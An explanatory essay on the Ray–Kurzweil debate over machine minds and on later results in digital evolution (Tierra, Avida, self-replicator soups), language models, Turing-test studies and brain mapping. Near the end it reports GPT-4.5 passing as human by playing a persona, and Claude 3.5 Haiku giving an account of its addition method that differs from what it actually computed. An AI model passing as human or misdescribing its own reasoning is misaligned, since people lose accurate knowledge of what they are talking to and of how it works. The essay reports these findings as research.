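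The robot engineers might suggest molecular switches or something like a DNA computer. Ray was sure they would never suggest neurons, which are enormous compared with the molecules in the flask, let alone a brain that needs blood, digestion, limbs and an ecological community to feed it. Evolution found all this because it has no preconceptions. People facing the digital medium are in the same position as the robots, so Ray concluded that they should let evolution explore it in the network reserve he had already proposed.

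The story makes a strong case that designers overlook most of what a medium can do, but it doesn't show that copying fails. The robots' molecular switches might compute well enough, though slowly, and a robot that wanted a robot-like mind in a flask would have reason to build them.

### Power, performance and likeness

Ray also accused Kurzweil of conflating three different achievements: matching a brain's raw computing power, performing as well as a human on tasks that need intelligence, and thinking the way a human does.

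Ray accepted that machines would someday reach the brain's computing power, which Kurzweil expected around 2020 based on the steady improvement of chips. But performance depends on software, which was not growing in complexity as fast as chips were gaining components. The largest programs of the time had tens of millions of lines of code, and Ray thought it unlikely that people could manage hundreds of millions. Space probes, operating systems and the Pentium chip were already failing at what he considered an alarming rate. He saw no evidence that people would ever design intelligent software.

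Ray expected digital and organic intelligences to differ as much as their media do, even where they performed equally well. He was certain that any artificial intelligences would be unlike ours, but "ambivalent about whether they will emerge at all".

Ray was no more confident that his own alternative, evolution, would work. Evolution is the only process known to have produced anything as complex as a human mind, but it did so in organic matter and might achieve little in a computer. Since Ray was unsure whether a digital intelligence could exist at all, he had little basis for his certainty about what it would be like, particularly when, as he himself stressed, we know of only one example of intelligence.

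### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil's main answer was that a machine can do what a part of the brain does without being made of the same material. He repeated the point in ISCID's *Live Moderated Chat* (2002), an online discussion of the book. He pointed to cochlear implants, which take over part of the work of the inner ear, and to a recently approved brain implant for Parkinson's disease. He argued that nobody thinks their users are less than human, and that no clear line separates these first replacements from a complete nonbiological equivalent of a brain. The examples show that function can survive a change of material, but they are a long way from a whole brain, and both devices depend on living nerve tissue.

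He also defended Turing, noting that Turing never made his test a requirement for intelligence. That is correct, but it doesn't answer Ray's complaint about where the test leads researchers. In the chat, Kurzweil himself called the test "very specifically a test of lying".

Kurzweil also addressed the objection that a brain may be too complex to build if people cannot manage programs of a billion lines. He answered that the brain's design is much smaller than the brain. In the chat, he put the human genome at 6 billion bits, or roughly 800 million bytes, and said that routine compression reduces it to about 24 million bytes (23 million in the book). About half of that describes the brain. By his count, a brain has about 100 trillion connections, so 12 million bytes could not list even one in a million of them. The genome instead sets up starting conditions and partly random wiring, and learning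 supplies the rest.

In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, the biologist PZ Myers (2010) attacked a later version of this argument. Kurzweil had explained that he was only answering people who thought building a brain would take trillions of lines of code, not proposing to build one from its genome. Myers replied that the genome is a seed, and that the interactions it sets off keep adding information.

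Kurzweil had already allowed for some of this by giving learning such a large role. But a program's length also depends on what the machine running it provides. Tierra's ancestor program takes up only 50 bytes, and it can reproduce only because much larger software supplies the processor and carries out the instructions. Carbon chemistry does the same for a genome by folding its proteins and moving its molecules, and a computer would have to supply a substitute. The 12 million bytes are therefore reasonable evidence against the claim that the brain's design is endlessly complicated, but a poor estimate of how much code a copy would need.

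Finally, Kurzweil thought that engineers could combine several approaches. His own work in pattern recognition used neural networks and evolutionary algorithms, which breed solutions by artificial selection, and he expected such methods to resemble natural processes more closely as knowledge of the brain improved. Machines could then add mathematical techniques that people cannot carry out in their heads. This weakens Ray's portrayal of Kurzweil as wanting only to duplicate people.

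Yet Kurzweil also made a point that supports Ray. The connections between neurons take about 5 milliseconds to reset, he explained, which is too slow for long chains of reasoning in real time, so the brain relies on trillions of connections working at once. In the two seconds before a ball arrives, a child has time for only about 400 steps in sequence, while a computer can execute billions. If the brain thinks the way it does to get around its slow parts, a mind with fast parts might not need to think that way, as Ray's principle would predict.

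### What were they disagreeing about?

Ray reported that the digital organisms evolved by then had contained at most several thousand bits of genetic information. He wrote that digital evolution would be a spectacular success if its potential came within several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of organic evolution's, but would "lose its luster" if it fell ten orders of magnitude short.

Kurzweil answered by comparing genome sizes. On his figures the gap is much smaller than ten orders of magnitude, since 24 million bytes is 192 million bits, or about 40,000 times a digital genome of 5,000 bits. But Ray had been describing a possible disappointment, and he added that there was no evidence yet about which outcome was more likely. Genome size does not show which is more likely, because anyone could have closed the gap by padding Tierra's programs with useless instructions, without digital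 evolution achieving anything more.

Ray and Kurzweil agreed on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both expected hardware to match the brain's computing power, but thought it would be useless without the right organization. In the chat, Kurzweil said that hand-written rules like those in expert systems would never produce human-level intelligence. Neither man thought a mind needed anything beyond the physical world. Ray guessed that Kurzweil would be content with any route to higher intelligence, human-like or not.

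Ray and Kurzweil disagreed about whether a human-like machine mind was feasible and whether it was worth the effort. Kurzweil had the stronger argument on feasibility. Ray showed that copying a brain would be extremely difficult, but his claim that it was impossible rested on the properties of metal. Kurzweil could also start from a working example, the human brain, while Ray's alternative depended on evolution, whose potential in computers he admitted was unknown.

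Ray's case is stronger on whether such a mind would be worth creating. He wanted an intelligence that would "complement rather than duplicate our talents and abilities", and there is little reason to start from a brain for work that people do badly, such as searching a terabyte of data in minutes. That reasoning fails when the whole purpose is to reproduce something human, such as a particular person's memories.

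### Ray's later view of minds

Ray later turned from digital evolution to the chemistry of the human mind. In *Future Minds, Mental Organs, and Ways of Knowing*, Ray (2011) proposed that the mind consists of dozens of "mental organs", perhaps more than a hundred. Each is the population of neurons that carry a particular type of receptor, and provides a different kind of experience. One type of serotonin receptor, for example, would underlie logic and language, while others would underlie compassion or the sense of home. He stressed that this hypothesis still needed experimental confirmation.

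Ray warned that people who hope to create artificial intelligence, emulate human minds or download them into machines usually start from logic, reason and language, which on his account involve only a small share of the mental organs. They leave out feeling and so miss much of what makes us human. Citing the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, he added that people cannot make judgments without emotion.

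In 2002, Ray thought engineers paid too much attention to human intelligence. By 2011, he was complaining that their idea of it was too narrow, and he thought it was good news for them that the brain has dedicated circuits for each mental function, since they might be able to study those circuits. The 2011 essay does not propose evolving minds in computers. Ray did not retract his earlier view, however, and the two are compatible, because knowing what is in a human mind is necessary for enhancing or copying one but not for creating an alien one.

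Ray's later work undercuts one of his original arguments. In 1994, his contrast between brains and computers depended on treating a chemical message as a single bit. The chemistry he described in 2002 was already much richer, and by 2011 he was counting more than three hundred types of receptor in the brain, each a possible source of different effects. Subtler chemistry makes a brain harder to copy, but it also weakens his explanation that the brain is designed as it is because each message carries so little information.

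## What have later experiments and today's AI shown?

Ray's alternative to copying the brain would work only if evolution inside a computer kept producing more complex programs. Tierra's first results did not settle whether evolution could do this, because it mostly made programs shorter. Over the next decade, Ray and others studied the question more directly.

### Four languages

*Evolution, Complexity, Entropy, and Artificial Reality* (Ray 1994) compares evolution in four machine languages. In the summer of 1992, a group met at the Santa Fe Institute to improve Tierra's original language but could not agree how. Ray therefore built all three proposed versions: his own, one from Kurt Thearling of the computer maker Thinking Machines, and one from Walter Tackett of Hughes Aircraft. The new languages differ mainly in how a program moves numbers between registers, the few slots where a processor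 keeps the values it is working on. Ray wrote a comparable ancestor program in each language, then made four runs in the original and eight in each of the others.

*Evolutionary Patterns in Four Different Worlds* reports the average size of the smallest program in each run, as a share of the ancestor's size.

| Language | Ancestor (instructions) | Smallest descendant | Average | Pattern of change |
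|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73 | 22 | 35% | Gradual, with occasional jumps |
| Thearling's | 94 | 54 | 60% | Gradual |
| Ray's new one | 93 | 34 | 48% | Gradual |
| Tackett's | 82 | 23 | 34% | Long pauses broken by jumps |

Ray (1996) wrote in *Evolvability and the Language* that no theory connected the structure of a language to how it evolves. This complicates his advice to respect the natural form of the computer. The hardware was always the same, yet fairly small choices about registers helped determine whether programs shrank to a third of their original size or stayed well above half. A disappointing result in one language is therefore weak evidence about digital evolution in general.

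Some of the surviving programs had more intricate code even though they had shrunk. *Complex Structures* reports that Tackett's ancestor used 8.39 processor cycles for each instruction it copied. A 43-instruction descendant used only 3.33, because it copied three instructions on each pass through its loop. Ray suggested that runs ending with longer programs had perhaps not got stuck at a poor solution, since those programs were the most efficient per instruction. However, the 43-instruction program needed 143 cycles to reproduce, while a 24-instruction program from another run needed 95. Selection in these runs favored small, fast programs, so by that standard the longer one does look stuck. Running the system longer produced no significant further evolution.

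### Network Tierra

In *Evolution of Complexity* (2000), Ray conceded that the original Tierra always ends in "permanent evolutionary stasis" and that its individual programs generally do not become more complex. He had built the network version to escape this. *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms* (Ray and Hart, 1999) describes the network version's ancestor, which grows into ten cells of two types. Two cells each copy half the genome. The other eight each collect data about a different machine on the network, then compare the data to find the machine offering the most processor time per organism, and the parent can send its offspring there.

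This sense should have been valuable. Tierra slept for twenty minutes whenever a computer's owner touched the keyboard or mouse, and an organism that migrated to a sleeping machine died. In one 48-hour sample, 37 percent of readings came from sleeping machines.

Ray's first goal was for the specialized cells to survive natural selection, and his second was for the number of cell types to then increase. Early tests met neither goal. Bugs made the sensory data unreliable, and organisms that sent their offspring to random machines did better than organisms that kept a useless sense. *Non-functional Sensory System* describes a typical descendant that had lost the genes for sensing and specialization and used only 125 of the 4,352 bytes in its genome.

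The tests also caused trouble outside the virtual computers, although the organisms had not escaped. By early 1997, about 140 machines in Japan, the United States and Europe were taking part. In February someone complained that the experiment was congesting the network, and Ray went back to local testing. Some of the traffic came from software bugs, and some from mutants that overused an instruction for querying other machines. Ray then removed that instruction.

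Ray (1998), in *Functional Sensory System*, reported that the specialized cells persisted indefinitely once the sensors were repaired. In several cases, evolution duplicated a gene, the two tissues each used one copy, and the copies gradually diverged in structure and function. Biologists think this process is important in the evolution of complex genomes. The number of cell types nevertheless stayed at two. Blakeslee's *Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment*, a New York Times report on a run across 150 computers, described mutations that seemed to mimic the transition from simple to more complex organisms. This description somewhat overstated the result, because Ray had written the two cell types into the ancestor himself.

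By 2000, Ray had reported a third cell type, which arose when the sensory cells split into two groups that did different parts of the original job. He called this the first indication that Network Tierra could produce the kind of increase behind the Cambrian explosion. It is a real but small gain in complexity under natural selection, and it depends on how one counts cell types. Ray assigned cells to different types if they executed different sets of instructions, and he acknowledged that such differences can be trivial.

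Ray (1997) had already admitted in *Evolution in other Media* that digital evolution had changed its replicators dramatically without producing "hierarchically organized complex structures comparable to the products of organic evolution," and the addition of one more cell type did little to change that.

### Measuring complexity and novelty

Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, tried to measure the complexity of Tierra's programs instead of judging it by eye. Length is a poor measure, because a long program can consist mostly of junk. Standish's measure depends on how many other programs would behave in the same way. For a program of length L, in a language with 32 instructions, it amounts to

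complexity = L − log₃₂(W),

where W is the number of programs of that length with the same behavior. Suppose a program has 80 instructions, and 20 of them could be anything without changing what it does. Then W is 32²⁰ and the complexity is 80 − 20 = 60 instructions.

Standish pitted programs against each other in pairs to see which behaved alike, and sorted those from one long run into 26 types. He gave larger programs proportionally more processor time so that they were not at a disadvantage. While the run executed six billion instructions, the longest program grew from 80 to 526 instructions, but complexity did not increase. The hand-written ancestor scored about 70 for complexity, higher than any of its listed descendants. A 397-instruction program that appeared more than halfway through scored 34.

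This is the clearest evidence against growing complexity in the original Tierra, although it comes from a single run that Standish did not consider especially long. The scores are estimates and depend on his definition of behavior. A program that did something new without affecting its contests with other programs would not score any higher for it.

In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) asked whether useful novelties keep accumulating. They gave each genotype a counter that rises by one for every time step it survives, assuming that a long-lived genotype is probably well adapted. To account for luck, they also ran a "neutral shadow" of the system, in which births and deaths happened at the same times but the organisms that reproduced or died were chosen at random. They then applied a similar method to families of organisms in the fossil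 record, using data sets of 7,111 and 3,358 families.

In the fossil record, diversity kept growing and new adaptive activity continued. In Echo, an artificial world by the computer scientist John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate, diversity always leveled off. Bedau and colleagues suspected that the same was true of every artificial system at the time, but Echo was the only one they tested in that paper, and it works quite differently from Tierra. *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems and in the Biosphere* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1998) had found the same contrast between the fossil record and two artificial models.

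Channon's *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* reports that his system Geb does pass the test. Some of the toy models in Maley's *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* also pass, but they are so simple that Maley concluded open-ended evolution must involve more than the test measures. Failing the test is therefore more informative than passing it.

### Paying for the intermediate steps

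Complex abilities did evolve in Avida, a system that Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created in 1993. Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2013) explain in *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* that Tierra selected only for rapid self-replication. Avida's programs copy themselves too, but they can also earn extra processor time by reading in binary numbers and performing tasks on them. Their language has a single logic instruction, NAND, from which a program can build every other logic function.

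In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) rewarded digital organisms for performing nine logic functions, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest was EQU, which compares two numbers bit by bit and outputs a 1 wherever they match. It takes at least five NAND operations. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50 populations, the researchers rewarded EQU but none of the simpler functions, and it never evolved. The populations that evolved EQU did so by reusing code that had performed simpler, rewarded functions.

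Avida falls between Ray's natural selection and ordinary artificial selection. Nobody picks the parents, and *Creativity in Evolution* groups an early version of Avida with Tierra as systems where selection comes from competition for limited resources. But Avida's experimenters chose to reward logic operations with processor time. Tierra had no such reward, so code for the logic operation EQU would only have given a program more to copy.

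The experiment supports Ray on one point, since it shows that a complex function can evolve gradually in a digital medium. It also shows that the environment must reward the intermediate steps, which Ray's reserve would have had to do. Ray hoped that idle computers and competing organisms would provide these rewards without a person choosing them. In Network Tierra, they did so for one sense, which Ray had written himself.

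### Digital evolution since 2024

Ray started Tierra with a program that could already reproduce, whereas Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started with random code in *Computational Life* (2024). Their main experiment used a soup of 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each. The system repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran them as one piece of code that could rewrite itself, and separated them again. No rule rewarded copying, yet self-replicating programs arose and took over within 16,000 rounds in about 40 percent of runs. Selection among these programs was then natural in Ray's sense.

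The researchers also obtained replicators in an emulation of the Z80, a commercial processor from the 1970s. Ray believed ordinary machine code was probably too brittle for evolution, and this result makes brittleness a less reliable safeguard than he supposed. It doesn't show that digital organisms could spread across real computers, because the experimenters still supplied the soup and the rules for mixing programs. Getting from random bytes to a replicator is an impressive step in complexity, but a replicator is roughly what Tierra started with.

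In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write and modify programs for Core War, an older game in which programs try to destroy each other in a shared memory. In each round, the system evolved a new program to defeat the winners of earlier rounds. Over many rounds, the programs became better at fighting human-written opponents they had never faced. Separate runs also converged on similar behavior, which fits Ray's idea that a medium has certain roles that evolution tends to find.

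Selection here was artificial, however, because the battle score determined which programs the system kept. The variation also came from a language model that had learned from human code and so proposed changes that a programmer might make, whereas Ray valued evolution because preconceptions don't guide it. The method may well produce useful programs better than unaided evolution does, but it is a poor test of what unaided evolution would produce.

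### Neural networks after all

The leading AI systems of late 2026 are neural networks trained largely on human writing, not products of digital evolution. Ray had criticized neural networks as a form borrowed from organic life. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of a text, and the training procedure adjusts billions of connection weights to reduce its errors. Like artificial selection, this procedure uses a scoring rule that people chose, but it calculates which way to change each weight instead of waiting for a helpful random mutation.

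Ray's narrower prediction was that free digital evolution would be highly unlikely to produce weighted connections. This remains untested because no such evolution has come close to producing a mind. Later results count against his doubt that imitating organic forms was a promising route, since the most productive approach anyone has found is a loose imitation of nerve cells.

The imitation is very loose, though. The parts of a modern language model pass each other lists of thousands of numbers, which are closer to the long messages Ray expected in a digital mind than to the pulses of a nerve cell. Ray also treated the medium as something a mind must adapt to. People have adapted neural networks to computers, but manufacturers have also changed computers to suit the networks, by building chips that do enormous numbers of multiplications at once.

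He was also partly right about software. In 2002, he saw no evidence that people would ever design intelligent programs, and these models gained their abilities through training, not from code that people wrote line by line. Kurzweil had expected learning to produce such abilities.

### Passing for human

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes a controlled version of Turing's game. Each interrogator chatted by text with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular sort of human character, interrogators chose it as the human 73 percent of the time. They were therefore right 27 percent of the time, far below the 70 percent that Turing had given as an upper limit. Without that instruction, GPT-4.5 was chosen 36 percent of the time. ELIZA, a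 simple chat program from the 1960s, was chosen 23 percent of the time.

The experiment tests whether strangers can spot a machine in a short conversation, and provides little evidence about how the machine thinks. At least for machines that learn from human text, it counts against Ray's expectation that a machine intelligence would be too alien for people to recognize. But the fall from 73 to 36 percent supports his complaint about the test, because much of the model's success came from an instruction to pretend.

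Studies of the models' internal workings give a more mixed picture. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the answer's approximate size while another calculated its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one, an explanation it had learned from people, although it had developed a different method for doing the addition itself.

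Other steps were easy to follow. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model internally represented Texas before it reached Austin, much as a person might. The researchers got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so these examples don't show how often a model reasons in either way.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a stranger method in three smaller models. The models represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral and add them by combining rotations, like moving the hands of a clock.

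Few people add like that, which gives some support to Ray's expectation of alien thinking, but his explanation for it fits less well. A computer naturally adds two whole numbers with a single processor instruction, which gives an exact answer. A language model executes a vast number of such instructions to reach the sum indirectly. That method is hardly natural for a computer, and probably owes more to the network's structure and training than to the machine it runs on.

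### Maps of brains

In 2002, Kurzweil expected people to reverse engineer the human brain within thirty years, or by 2032. Brain mapping has since advanced substantially. *Neuronal Wiring Diagram of an Adult Brain* (Dorkenwald et al., 2024) maps a whole fruit fly brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. The MICrONS Consortium (2025) mapped a cubic millimeter of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections, and recorded the activity of many of the same neurons in the living animal. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as the fly's, and nobody has mapped one at this level of detail.

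A wiring diagram also leaves out most of the chemistry that Ray emphasized, so it is not a working copy of a brain. *A Drosophila Computational Brain Model Reveals Sensorimotor Processing* (Shiu and colleagues, 2024) describes a computer model built from the fly's wiring, in which every neuron is a simple threshold unit. The model included which connections excite and which inhibit, but it had no hormones or diffusing gases. It still predicted which neurons would make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed, and experiments on living flies confirmed most of the predictions tested. Much of the chemistry can apparently be left out when modeling a feeding reflex. Kurzweil's plan would require the same to be true of memory and personality, or a way to model the chemistry too.
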